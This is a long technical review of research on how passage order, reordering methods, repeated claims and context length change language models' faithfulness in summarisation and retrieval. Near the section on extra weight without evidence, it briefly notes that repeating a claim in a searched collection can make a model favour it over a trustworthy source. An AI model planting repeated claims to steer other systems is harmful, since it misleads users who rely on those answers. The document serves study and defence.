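Wan and colleagues, whose test of judge models was discussed earlier, also measured how position affects faithfulness. They had language models summarise news stories, scientific papers and sets of abstracts, usually five documents or sections at a time, though one collection, SummHay, had 100 documents per summary. MiniCheck, a small model trained for the purpose, judged whether the documents supported each sentence of the summary.

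Scoring a summary against each document in turn is a misleading way to look for position bias. If a summary of five documents has five sentences, each supported by a different document, it scores only 20% against any single document, even though it contains no errors. If one document supported three of the sentences, the summary would score 60% against that document and seem more faithful to it, when it only covers it more fully.

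To remove this effect of coverage, Wan and colleagues applied the rule mentioned earlier and kept only each sentence's best score across the documents. The best-matching document counts as the sentence's source, and the summary in the example scores 100%. An invented sentence has no real source, so its assignment to a document is partly arbitrary, but a separate program for matching sentences to documents produced similar curves.

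In most collections, sentences about the middle documents were less faithful than those about the first and last. The two Mixtral models had a stronger bias towards the beginning. On SummHay, Gemini 1.5 Pro was instead most faithful to the middle documents, though its average faithfulness was lower than that of GPT-4o and Claude Opus.

The researchers then reordered the documents for GPT-4o. They ranked each document by its similarity to a reference summary, and put the most important ones at the top, in the middle or at the end. The table shows the faithfulness scores out of 100:

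| Collection | Original order | Key documents at the top | In the middle | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv (scientific papers) | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| PubMed (medical papers) | 91.3 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| MultiNews (news stories) | 92.2 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| MultiXScience (abstracts) | 70.1 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| SummHay (100 documents) | 73.5 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

Wan and colleagues conclude that summaries were generally most faithful when the documents kept their original order or the key documents came first, but their scores don't support putting the key documents first. Of the three sorted orders, that one didn't score best in any collection. Putting the key documents in the middle scored best on the papers, by about a point, but worst on the news stories and abstracts. On SummHay, putting them at the end scored 21.9 points higher than putting them first,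 which fits the preference for recent text in very long contexts.

The small differences deserve little weight. The news stories and abstracts were originally in random order, and that order scored higher than all three sorted orders in both collections. If only the position of the key documents mattered, it should have scored between the best and worst sorted orders, so chance or some side effect of sorting must account for a point or two. The 6-point drop for abstracts in the middle and the large differences on SummHay are harder to dismiss.

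Telling the model to focus on the top or bottom documents tended to make its summary somewhat more faithful to them. Telling it to focus on the middle documents worked less reliably. On the medical papers, summaries were most faithful to the middle documents when the model was told to focus on the top ones.

More elaborate methods made the summaries less faithful. In step-by-step updating, the model summarises the first document, then revises that summary as it receives each new document. At each step, it tended either to keep the existing summary or to rely on the newest document. The final summary was therefore faithful to the first or the last document, and in some collections it included nothing from certain documents in between.

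In hierarchical merging, the model summarises every document separately and then combines the summaries. This treats the documents equally at first, but it also scored below the ordinary prompt, probably because the final step uses only the summaries. If a partial summary contains an error, or drops a qualification such as "during the first six months", the model has nothing to check it against. Summarising the documents in every possible order and combining the results did no better, perhaps for the same reason. All these methods then show the model its own account of the source instead of the source itself, whereas Diehl and Lim stored exact sentences for the final answer.

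A model can also miss a passage and still get a high faithfulness score, because declining to answer doesn't lower the score. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) reports faithfulness scores at different depths of long contexts. With an ordinary prompt, Claude 4.5 Haiku occasionally invented answers at some depths. Telling the models not to make anything up brought most of them close to perfect faithfulness. But GPT-5 mini's perfect scores occurred exactly where it failed to retrieve anything, because it was refusing to answer. Using faithfulness scores to find the best position for a passage therefore also requires measuring how often the model reports the passage's content.

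### Sorting passages by the attention they receive

If a model uses the end of its context best, a program could move the relevant passage there, but it would first have to identify that passage. *Attention Sorting Combats Recency Bias In Long Context Language Models* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2023) uses the model's attention to do this. The model generates one token of its answer, and the program adds up the attention that each passage received. The program then sorts the passages so that the one with the most attention comes last. It repeats these steps several times before the model answers in full.

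The method relies on their observation that a relevant passage gets more attention than an irrelevant one *in the same position*. It may still get less than an irrelevant passage nearer the end, so one sort is often not enough. Suppose there are five passages, position alone gives them attention of 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8, and relevance triples a passage's attention. A relevant passage in first place gets 3, while the others get 1, 2, 4 and 8, so the first sort moves it only to third place. There it gets 6, so the second sort moves it to fourth place. There it gets 12, so the third sort moves it to the end.

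Peysakhovich and Lerer tested this with short biographies of invented people, such as Amalia Varela, an Argentine economist who supports a Buenos Aires football club. Because the people were invented, the models had to answer from the text rather than from their training. At 30,000 tokens, each context held about 180 biographies, of which only one was relevant. Repeated sorting more than doubled the accuracy of two of the small open models. A third, trained specially to answer questions from long texts, matched or exceeded Claude 2.

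Each round of sorting requires another pass through the whole context. In the example above, dividing each passage's attention by the share due to its position would give the relevant passage a score of 3 and every other passage a score of 1, so a single sort would be enough. Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this correction on the same kind of biographies in *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*. They estimated the effect of position from the passages that received little attention, since almost all of these are irrelevant, and adjusted every score for it.

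On YaRN-Llama-2-7B, a model with a strong preference for recent text, accuracy was 35.8% without sorting, 47.2% after one ordinary sort, and 70.7% after five rounds of ordinary sorting. The correction raised accuracy from 47.2% to 55.8%, which closed about a third of the gap between one round and five. On a Llama 2 model trained for long contexts, one ordinary sort already reached 94.8%, which left little room for improvement, and the correction changed nothing.

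Tang and colleagues suggest that repeated sorting does more than correct for position, but they did not identify what else it does. An inaccurate estimate of the position effect could explain the correction's shortfall equally well. If anything, the scores overstate how well the correction works, because its settings came from the same questions used to score it. An automated research system designed and ran the experiment and wrote most of the paper, and human researchers confirmed that the results came from code that had been run.

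All these models date from 2023 or build on models from that year. A current model whose accuracy varies by 2 to 4 points has much less to gain from sorting. Attention sorting also needs access to a model's internals, as does the method Basu and colleagues used to pick excerpts.

### When a real search supplies the passages

In most of the tests so far, the researchers made sure exactly one passage contained the answer. Real search results may contain several useful passages or none, and misleading ones may appear in the best positions. Cuconasu and colleagues asked whether position still matters under those conditions.

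They first measured how distracting a passage is. They gave a model a question and one irrelevant passage, and told it to decline if the passage didn't contain the answer. The distracting effect is 1 minus the probability that the model declines. The threshold for a hard distractor is 0.8, and weak distractors score below 0.2.

With one useful passage and four weak distractors, Qwen 2.5 7B scored between 79.0% and 82.7% depending on where the useful passage was placed, and scored highest when that passage came last. Replacing one weak distractor with a hard one lowered the score by about 6 points when the hard distractor was in the middle and about 7 when it was last. A single misleading passage therefore lowered the score more than putting the useful passage in a bad position. The positions that favour a useful passage also make a misleading one more harmful.

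Real search programs tend to put both useful and distracting passages near the top of their results. For more than 60% of questions, the first ten results from the better search methods included at least one hard distractor. The methods that found more useful passages also found more distracting ones.

The researchers then took the first five results from a real search and arranged them in five ways. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over three sets of questions:

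| Order of the five passages | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked first | 68.5 | 74.3 |
| Highest-ranked last, next to the question | 71.3 | 74.4 |
| Random | 71.0 | 74.6 |
| Highest-ranked where the model uses useful passages best | 71.7 | 74.3 |
| Highest-ranked where distractors do least harm | 70.8 | 75.5 |

None of these orders differed significantly from a random one. The orders in the last two rows place the highest-ranked passages in nearly opposite positions but have similar scores, as one would expect if good positions help useful and misleading passages alike. With ten passages and a different search set-up, one order beat random order by 2.1 points, the only exception among the combinations tested.

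Llama's flat scores may partly reflect memorized answers, because it could answer 74.6% of one question set and 92.2% of another with no passages. Qwen could answer far fewer without passages and still showed no significant effect, so memory can't be the whole explanation.

*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) supports the same conclusion for short lists. It estimated how much each passage contributed to the answer. When the passages were in ranked order and the prompt described them that way, the first ones contributed most. When the passages were shuffled, the contributions were spread evenly across positions. The models apparently relied on the top passages because of their content, not their position.

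Any method that emphasises a passage relies on that passage being the right one. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, recommends comparing different ways of emphasising the same passage, and including a case in which the emphasised passage is wrong. For a tenant's question about notice, the wrong-passage test would move clause 9, on repairs, next to the question. If the answer then changes to thirty days, the new order has made the model easier to steer without making it more faithful to the agreement.

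### Relevance order and document order

A search program usually gives a model the most relevant excerpts first, even when they all come from one document. *In Defense of RAG in the Era of Long-Context Language Models* (Yu, Xu and Akkiraju, 2024) proposes choosing excerpts by relevance but presenting them in the order they appear in the document. If the search picks excerpts 212, 14 and 90, in that order of relevance, the model receives 14, 90 and 212.

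Laitenberger, Manning and Liu (2025), in *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models*, compared the two orders directly. They cut documents into excerpts of at most 100 tokens and gave models the same excerpts in both arrangements. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy in per cent on 229 multiple-choice questions about texts that averaged 184,000 tokens:

| Total length of excerpts, in tokens | Most relevant first | Document order |
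|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 76.2 | 75.6 |
| 5,000 | 82.6 | 85.9 |
| 10,000 | 86.0 | 90.0 |
| 20,000 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| 30,000 | 87.8 | 93.1 |
| 40,000 | 86.6 | 91.9 |

Putting excerpts in document order made no difference at 1,500 tokens, although Laitenberger and colleagues write that it performed better at every length. Fifteen or so excerpts have little continuity to restore. Three hundred include many that were adjacent or close together in the original text, and sorting by relevance separates them.

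Their results on QuALITY, a set of 2,086 questions about shorter texts, isolate the effect of order even better. These texts have 2,000 to 8,000 tokens, so with a limit of 8,000 tokens GPT-4o received nearly all of each one in either order. It scored 90.4% with the pieces in document order and 85.9% with them in order of relevance, so putting them out of sequence lowered its score by 4.5 points.

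The same study offers some evidence that partial summaries do harm. RAPTOR, which searches generated summaries along with the original passages, scored 85.0% at 30,000 tokens on the long texts, compared with 87.8% for the same set-up without the summaries.

These scores measure accuracy, and the researchers didn't test how many questions GPT-4o could answer without the excerpts. But the model's memory was the same for both orders, so the difference in scores must come from how it used the text.

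Laitenberger and colleagues and Cuconasu and colleagues tested different kinds of reordering, so their findings conflict less than they appear to. Cuconasu and colleagues moved five or ten separate Wikipedia passages into positions that a model favours. Such passages seldom depend on one another, so there was no sequence to restore. Laitenberger and colleagues restored the sequence of a single text, where a later passage may refer to "she" or "the letter" and make sense only after an earlier one. This result is therefore better evidence about continuity than about position bias.

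Relevance order can still help when each excerpt stands on its own. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* tested this by planting facts in long texts, retrieving a fixed set of excerpts, and having a second program re-sort them by relevance. Accuracy rose in 15 of 20 combinations of model and text length, stayed the same in three and fell in two. Each combination had only eight questions, based on the same four planted facts, so the 20 results are far from independent. *Rank4Gen* (2026) tested every possible order of the relevant documents for each question and found that order changes answers even when every document is relevant. However, some difference between the best and worst of so many orders is inevitable, and finding a good order in advance is a harder problem.

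The two orders differ most when one passage modifies another. In the agreement described earlier, clause 30 cuts the sixty days' notice in clause 14 to thirty during the first six months. Suppose that clause 2 defines "notice" and a tenant in the third month asks how much notice to give. A search may rank clause 30 first because it mentions both notice and the first six months, followed by clause 14 and then clause 2. The model would read the exception before the rule, and the rule before the definition of its main term. Because of causal attention, its representation of clause 30 could not draw on clause 14. Document order puts the definition first, then the rule, then the exception.

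Document order leaves position to chance, so clause 14 may land in the middle of a long set of excerpts. For a model whose accuracy varies by a few points with position, the resulting loss is probably smaller than the 4 or 5 points that Laitenberger and colleagues gained. For a small model with a strong bias toward recent text, such as YaRN-Llama-2-7B, the loss could be much larger.

Separate documents have no shared original order. A tenant with an agreement and a letter from the agent could keep the excerpts from each document together, in their original order, and decide which document goes last. Laitenberger and colleagues tested only single documents, so their results don't show whether the gain would carry over to several documents.

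## Experiments in which one of two conflicting claims is repeated

When two texts in a context disagree, showing one of them twice usually moves a model's answer towards it, although the copy adds no evidence. This is repetition bias, a preference for a claim because it appears more often. In the most direct test, one source shown twice swayed models almost as much as two different sources that agreed. Each further copy tends to have less effect, and some answers may never change, however many times a different answer appears in the prompt.

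### Two birth dates for Sarah Kim

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested whether models respond to the number of sources or to the number of copies. They used 373 fictional people, buildings, products and other entities, so parametric memory could not favour either claim. They made 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions by changing one detail at a time. In one pair, two tables describe a small business owner called Sarah Kim. The tables differ only in her date of birth, which is 15 October 1986 in one and 14 August 1987 in the other. The model reads both tables and has to pick a date.

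A table can also name its source, such as a government agency, a newspaper, a private individual or a social media user, all of them invented. To measure how much the sources matter, the researchers compare the probability of an answer with and without them:

source preference = *P*(answer, sources named) − *P*(answer, no sources named)

Suppose a model gives the 1986 date a probability of 48% when neither table has a source. The probability rises to 70% when a civil registry is named above the 1986 table and a social media user above the other. The model's preference for the registry is the difference, 22 percentage points. Subtracting the first probability removes the effect of any preference for the date itself. The researchers also ran every pair in both orders, because many models were more likely to choose the table in a particular position.

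They tested 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Eleven of them preferred government agencies and newspapers to both kinds of individual. In the overall ranking, government agencies came first and newspapers second.

The main experiment set the lowest-ranked sources against the highest. One table came from a government agency, and the conflicting claim came from social media in three different arrangements. The table shows how far each arrangement shifted the source preference, in points, compared with one table on each side:

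| Support for the social media claim | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Two users who agree, each with a separate table | 33.90 |
| The same two users, both named above a single table | 6.17 |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30.04 |

The shift depended mostly on the number of tables. If the models had counted sources, both arrangements with two users would have had a similar effect, and showing one user's table twice would have had none. A second table from the same user moved the preference by 30 points, and attributing it to a different user added only about 4 more. Every model favoured social media over the government agency in both arrangements that showed the table twice, but kept to the government's version when there was a single table.

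The figure of 6.17 may understate how much real agreement influences models, because a second username in a table heading is easy to overlook. A sentence stating that two people had reported the same date might have had a larger effect. But overlooking the username wouldn't explain why an exact copy from the same user had such a large effect.

Most models also preferred a claim with no source to a sourced one when the table containing the unsourced claim appeared twice. Repetition bias was strongest when neither claim had a source, so sources limit the bias somewhat.

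### A warning helps a little, and training helps more

Schuster and colleagues then told the models to assess the credibility of the sources, adding, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This weakened the bias but in most cases did not restore the original ranking of sources.

Training worked better. The researchers recorded the probabilities that Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, gave for prompts with one table for each claim. They then trained a copy of the model to give the same probabilities when one of the tables appeared twice. The training data covered only 12 entities, with newspapers and private individuals as sources. The test used the other 361 entities, with government agencies and social media users as sources.

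The training, combined with a prompt about credibility, reduced the effect of repetition from 33.2 points to 7.2 in conflicts between government and social media. In conflicts between a government table and one without a source, the effect fell from 45.9 points to 9.55. The model's preference for the government table in these conflicts also fell, from 29.6 points to 21.5.

The training had a side effect that could matter in practice. The model learned to discount identical text, even when it came from two sources that agreed. It treated two agreeing users with separate tables more like two users named above one table than it had before training.

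All these results come from forced choices between two answers, with no reasoning or written reply. In a separate test without repetition, the researchers added the option "Can't be answered". When the tables had no sources, Qwen2.5-32B gave this option an average probability of 59% and OLMo-2-32B gave it only 0.2%, a difference that a forced choice between two answers hides. A newer model that reasons before answering might also detect that two of the three tables are identical, which the tested models had no way to report.

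### Did earlier studies find a majority effect or a copying effect?

Researchers had known for some years that models tend to follow the majority. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, gave models several passages, some supporting the model's own answer from memory and some contradicting it. The table shows how often, in per cent, two models kept to their own answer on questions about people and things, counting only replies that matched one side or the other:

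| Passages for and against the model's answer | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for, 2 against | 3.7 | 8.9 |
| 1 for, 2 against | 30.0 | 50.3 |
| 1 for, 1 against | 43.0 | 65.4 |
| 2 for, 2 against | 63.3 | 75.4 |
| 2 for, 1 against | 86.2 | 91.0 |
| 2 for, 0 against | 99.8 | 99.8 |

The models' answers followed the side with more passages, but their memory also had an effect. GPT-4 kept its own answer half the time when two of three passages contradicted it. The passages on each side were different texts, so Xie and colleagues could not tell whether the models were responding to the amount of text or the number of apparent sources.

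*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) came closer to separating the effect of repetition from that of independent support. It used controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power is renewable. One set of prompts contained up to ten different documents that opposed the model's initial answer, and the other contained rewordings of a single opposing document. The four models changed their answers in 63% to 68% of cases with the different documents and in 70% to 77% with the rewordings. If the models had weighed independent support, the different documents should have changed their answers more often.

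Different documents worked better than rewordings when only one or two documents contradicted the model. They also regained some of their advantage when the context already contained one document on each side of the question. In that case, Llama-3.1-70B responded more to different documents than to rewordings, although some smaller models did not.

Naphade also reports that step-by-step reasoning changed the models' probabilities by less than half a percentage point on average. This was a weak test of reasoning because the models reasoned only after they had given an initial answer. It resembles the tests by Jeripity Venkata, in which models' answers were harder to change once given.

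### Three capitals of Xaltruvia

Copies are harder to notice in a long document than in three short tables. Kurfalı and Östling (2025), in *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, planted three incompatible statements in about 5,000 words of Wikipedia text. For example, each statement named a different capital for the invented country Xaltruvia (Dralveth, Fyrundell or Zequarith). Each statement appeared once, twice or five times. No answer was correct, so the researchers could study what made a model choose one statement over the others.

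They report the effect of repetition as an odds ratio, *r*, for each model. If nothing else set the three statements apart, a repeated statement would win with probability *r*/(*r* + 2), while a ratio of 1 would leave it at one in three. The table converts their ratios into these probabilities, in per cent, for texts on an unrelated topic with all the statements together at the beginning:

| Model | Two copies | Five copies |
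|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93 | 97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72 | 74 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 84 | 80 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 64 | 54 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 43 | 83 |

In all of these six models except GPT-4.1-nano, the second copy produced most or all of the effect, and three more copies added little. These estimates are for one layout, and the effect was often weaker in others. When the statements were together in the middle of the text, GPT-4o-mini gave the repeated statement a probability of about 64% with two copies, instead of 95%. In most models, repetition also had less effect when the surrounding text was on the same topic as the question.

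Most of the models' written answers did not mention that the text contradicted itself. Across ten models, 82.6% of the answers gave only one of the three names, 14.2% gave more than one and 3.1% declined to answer. But in a preliminary test with 50 texts, two larger models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, consistently noticed the contradiction and usually refused to choose. Kurfalı and Östling did not test them further because of this consistency and the cost.

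A later study found that newer models could fail at a similar task. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, Östling and Kurfalı (2026) placed two conflicting names in collections of news articles, such as two original singers of the same invented band. The two names usually appeared in different languages. With about 1,000 words of text, GPT-5.2 gave just one name in all 2,400 of its answers. With about 25,000 words, it gave both names in 13 of 2,400. The best result among the other 11 models was from GPT-5-mini, which gave both names in 23 of 2,400 answers on the shorter texts.

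The prompt partly explains these numbers, because it told the models to answer with only the full name. In a smaller test without that instruction, the models reported more contradictions but still missed a large majority. The researchers also used the lowest reasoning setting. They note that in other researchers' experiments, strong models found somewhat more than half of the contradictions when told to look for them and allowed to reason. The models Naphade tested also detected conflicts about 90% of the time when asked about them. Models therefore seem better at detecting contradictions than at mentioning them when the user has asked for something else.

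In a talk on this work, *Conflict Blindness*, Kurfalı (2026) uses "conflict blindness" for answers that leave out conflicting evidence. Unlike an invented answer, such an answer has support in part of the context. For example, a model might tell the tenant "thirty days", as in the agent's letter, without mentioning that the agreement requires sixty.

The multilingual study shows that a claim's language, which has no bearing on its truth, can also decide whether a model chooses it. The study doesn't measure repetition, because each name appeared only once. When the researchers swapped the languages of the two names, the models switched names and stayed with the same language in up to about a tenth of cases. In those cases, they tended to choose claims in any of the other four languages over claims in Russian, although they could generally find a name in Russian text when nothing contradicted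 it.

### Why more copies eventually stop mattering

Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* that, under certain conditions, a model can still favor a different answer no matter how many times the prompt repeats a claim. They consider a prompt with a question, a block of text repeated *N* times, and a short ending such as "Answer:". As *N* grows without limit, the model's internal state at the end of the prompt approaches a fixed value, and so do the probabilities of the next token.

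A toy calculation helps to explain why. Suppose each copy of "The notice period is sixty days" receives attention *w*, and everything else in the context receives *c* in total. The copies' combined share of attention is then *Nw*/(*Nw* + *c*). With *w* = 1 and *c* = 4, the share grows like this:

| Copies | Share of attention |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 5 | 56% |
| 10 | 71% |
| 100 | 96% |

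The second copy raises the share by 13 percentage points, while the ninety copies after the tenth raise it by only 25 in total. The share cannot exceed 100%, which limits how much repeating the claim can add.

Whether repeating the claim changes the answer depends on how strongly the model's memory favours the other answer. Suppose the claim raises the score of "sixty days" by 10 times its share of attention, and the model's memory favours "thirty days" by a fixed amount. If that amount is 1, a single copy is enough, because it raises the score by 2. If it is 6, the answer changes with the seventh copy. If it is 12, no number of copies changes the answer, because the increase always stays below 10.

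The toy model has only one attention step, while a Transformer has many attention heads in each of many layers. It assumes that all copies receive equal attention and don't affect one another, although under causal attention later copies can draw on earlier ones. It also treats the influence of memory as fixed, but in a real model the repeated text can change it.

The proof handles these complications for models that mark position with rotary position embedding, a common method in which the attention between two tokens depends on their contents and the distance between them. As the distance grows, the attention a given token receives rises and falls within fixed bounds. These fluctuations average out as the number of copies grows, so the first layer's output settles. The second layer then receives almost the same input from most copies. Applying the same argument to each later layer extends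 the result to the whole model.

The theorem assumes causal attention, no other method of marking position, and an unlimited context window. The numbers inside the model must stay within bounds, and small changes in a layer's input must produce only correspondingly small changes in its output. The repeated block has to be identical every time, so the result doesn't cover paraphrases or new evidence. Real context windows are finite, so a real prompt can only approach the limit.

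To work out which answer the model gives in the limit, as more copies are added, Hu and colleagues subtract the score of the model's original answer from the score of the repeated one. The model eventually gives the repeated answer if this difference settles above zero, and its original answer if it settles below zero. The theorem doesn't require the difference to move steadily towards its limit, so the model's answer could change after a few copies and later change back.

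The researchers tested six models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. After 1,000 copies, at least 87% of the components they measured had settled to within a tenth of the total shift, and 34% to 95% had settled to within a hundredth, depending on the model and the questions. They also estimated the limit from the models' internal states and used the estimate to predict whether an answer would change. On average, these predictions were right 80% to 86% of the time.

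That accuracy provides little evidence that the method can recognise answers that repetition will never change, whose existence is the most surprising part of the theory. Hu and colleagues also report F1, a score that gives no credit for correctly predicting the negative outcome, which here is presumably an unchanged answer. For five of the six models, accuracy and F1 together imply that roughly nine in ten or more of the correct predictions were that the answer would change.

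A thousand copies is also far more than anyone would normally put in a prompt. The results with two and five copies are more useful in practice, and they mostly fit the theory that the effect levels off. Li and colleagues had also found that most of the change in GPT-4's answers came with the second copy.

### Extra weight without extra evidence

Anyone who can add text to a collection that a model searches can exploit repetition bias by adding several copies of a claim, which can make the model give the claim more weight without any new evidence for it. A trustworthy source that contradicts the claim may not prevent this, since a repeated social media post outweighed a government record in all 13 models that Schuster and colleagues tested.

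One claim can end up repeated more often than another without anyone intending it. News sites reprint the same agency report, and companies keep old versions of a document next to the current one. In the tenant's case, the agent may have attached the letter to three emails, while the agreement is in the folder only once. A search for "notice period" could then return "thirty days" three times and "sixty days" once.

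Conflicts of this kind are common on at least some questions. *Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References* describes a set of 1,814 real-world questions, each with about ten web paragraphs. The paragraphs explicitly contradicted each other on 57.2% of the questions. The set was made to study conflict, so the rate for ordinary searches is probably lower.

The same bias is also a problem for re-presentation. In Li and colleagues' experiment, repeating a sentence swayed answers even though the sentence was invented. If a program brings back clause 14 before the model answers, the model is more likely to answer "sixty days", or "thirty days" if the program brings back the agent's letter instead. Either excerpt can lead the model to give one figure when it should have reported that the two documents conflict.

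Full repetition avoids part of this problem because it copies both sides equally. One agreement and one letter become two of each, and their relative shares of attention in the toy calculation stay the same. A real model may still change its answer. ChatGPT kept to its own answer 43.0% of the time when Xie and colleagues gave it one passage on each side, and 63.3% of the time when they gave it two on each side. But the added passages were new texts, not copies, so this only hints that equal repetition might favour one side.

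### Removing copies without losing agreement

The obvious remedy is to delete duplicates before the model sees them, and Naphade recommends this. Deleting exact copies seems to cost little. Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, gave four small models documents about fictional events and asked questions that the models could almost never answer without them. Nothing in the documents conflicted with the right answer. Since the answers had to come from the documents, accuracy here is also a fair measure of faithfulness. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on 1,900 questions:

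| Documents supplied | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One document | 72.6% |
| Five exact copies of it | 72.1% |
| Five paraphrases of it | 71.6% |
| That document and four others with the same fact | 87.8% |

The other three models showed a similar pattern. Adding four different documents raised accuracy by 11 to 24 percentage points across all four models. *CUE-R* (2026) also found little change from duplicating a retrieved passage. On 60 questions, Qwen3-8B answered 58.3% correctly without a duplicate and 56.7% or 58.3% with one, depending on where the copy was placed.

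Repeating a document had a large effect when something contradicted it and little effect otherwise. This suggests that repetition in these experiments mostly changed which of two competing claims the model chose, and did little to help it find or understand a claim.

They also show that a system could lose the gain by removing too many documents. If it kept only one for each fact, Llama-3.1-8B would be back at 72.6%. Ross and colleagues credit the gain to the variety of document types, such as news stories, blogs and encyclopedia entries. A simpler explanation is that some documents state the fact more clearly. In a larger set of 2,756 questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 84.6% when its single document was an encyclopedia entry but 61.9% when it was a social media post, so a mixed set usually contains at least one easy text. Different documents still helped when the researchers repeated the test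 with documents that did not contain the wording of the answer, but some of those documents could still have been clearer than others.

Agreement between sources can also be evidence that a claim is true. Suppose two newspapers give 1986 as Sarah Kim's year of birth and a third gives 1987. Assume that one of these years is correct, that both were equally likely beforehand, and that each newspaper is right 80% of the time. If all three checked the date independently, the odds in favour of 1986 are

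(0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4

That gives 1986 an 80% probability of being correct. If one of the two agreeing newspapers copied the other, there is only one independent report on each side, and the probability is 50%. A system will therefore be too confident if it counts every text when a newspaper has copied, and will lose good evidence if it removes every matching text when the newspapers worked independently.

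Wording alone often can't show whether a repeated claim comes from independent reporting or from copying. Two reporters who checked the same register may both write "She was born on 15 October 1986", while a rewritten press release can look like original reporting. Deleting duplicates would have solved the problem in Schuster and colleagues' experiment, but they argue that it would be harder in a realistic system, and wrong to do without regard to the source.

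One compromise is to keep a single copy of the text and list everyone who supports it. This is similar to naming two users above one table, which shifted the models' preference by only about 6 points. The compromise would therefore stop copies from dominating, but models like those tested might also give real agreement too little weight.

Kurfalı proposes grouping related passages and pointing out disagreements before the model answers. For the tenant, the program would supply the agreement once and the letter once, with a note that they give different notice periods. The note would encourage the model to report both figures, however many copies of the letter were in the folder. Kurfalı lists this as future work, so whether it makes answers more faithful is still unknown.

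## Experiments in which more copies or more text make answers worse

Repeating a prompt can help a model, but the extra copies and the added length can each make answers worse. Most of the 13 models tested were less likely to continue with a word after it had appeared 30 times than after it had appeared a few times. Small models failed problems that they could still recite word for word when thousands of blank spaces separated the problem from the question. In newer models, some of the largest declines in performance come from passages that look relevant but point to a wrong answer.

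### Thirty copies of one word

In *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) gave open models a prompt that began with one noun repeated up to 30 times, and measured how likely the model was to write that noun next. In one version, the model continued directly after the copies, as in "river river river". In the other, the copies were followed by the start of a new sentence, such as "The word I keep thinking about is", and the model continued from there.

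Directly after the copies, the noun's probability climbed and levelled off at about 20 copies in the three models that Wang tested this way. After the new sentence, the average probability rose and then fell in 12 of 13 models. The table shows five of them:

| Model | Copies at the peak | Probability at the peak | Probability at 30 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3 | 0.223 | 0.065 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5 | 0.125 | 0.062 |
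| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | 0.134 | 0.106 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10 | 0.058 | 0.042 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 30 | 0.101 | 0.101 |

Wang also reports a drop in all 13 models, but this statistic compares each noun's highest probability at any number of copies with its probability at 30. The difference can't be negative, and almost any fluctuation in a curve counts as a drop. The average curves are better evidence, but they depend on the sentence's wording. With each of four other sentences, such as "The topic was", Qwen2.5-7B's average was highest at 30 copies.

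Wang tested four models with the copies removed or replaced by 30 random nouns or 30 copies of "table". The probability of the original noun fell to about 0.001 or less. It was higher with 30 words of related meaning (0.012 to 0.031) and highest with 30 exact copies (0.042 to 0.260).

These controls explain the rise better than the fall. One could test whether length causes the fall by keeping three copies of the noun and adding 27 other words. The closest test was Wang's pilot, in which the prompt stated the answer once at the start. Adding more and more unrelated words after the answer did not produce a rise and fall. In three of four models, adding copies of the answer did, though the drop was only 6% to 14% of the peak. The fall also appeared with sentences that ask for the repeated word, such as "The word repeated above is", so models predicting a new topic could explain it only partly.

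In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the copies' total share of attention grew from about 11% with three copies to 47% with 30, while the noun's probability halved. In the earlier toy calculation for repeated claims, a larger share of attention always favoured the claim, so a real model must differ from that calculation in some important way. The proof that the effect of repetition eventually settles down allows for such a reversal before then.

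Wang's experiment does not measure accuracy or faithfulness. The prompt "The word I keep thinking about is" has no correct answer in a source, and 30 copies of one noun do not resemble a document. Wang also gave the models raw text without the usual chat format. The experiment is a reason to doubt that more copies are always better, and it fits the finding by Xu, Tao and colleagues that re-reading a question helped most at two or three readings. It is weak evidence against a second copy. Wang did not test two copies, but 11 of the 13 average curves peaked at three or more, and even 30 copies worked far better than none.

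### What length costs by itself

Long prompts usually contain more distracting material than short ones, so it is hard to tell whether the length or the distraction lowers accuracy. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, separated the two by putting filler between the facts of a problem and its question. They first checked whether models could still recite the problem exactly. With 30,000 tokens of essays in between, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 exam problems perfectly, as many as without the essays, but its accuracy on the same problems fell by 24.2%.

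The researchers then made the filler less distracting, first by replacing the essays with blank spaces and then by masking the filler so that the model couldn't use it. The table shows accuracy in per cent with masked filler. In the variable sums, the prompt gives values for 50 variables and the model has to add three of them.

| Model and task | No filler | 7,500 masked tokens | 30,000 masked tokens |
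|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, variable sums | 97.0 | 62.0 | 47.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 86.1 | 82.8 | 66.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 62.8 | 46.9 | 41.7 |
| Mistral-7B, variable sums | 66.0 | 55.0 | 32.0 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 64.5 | 59.7 | 49.4 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 53.8 | 46.3 | 42.0 |

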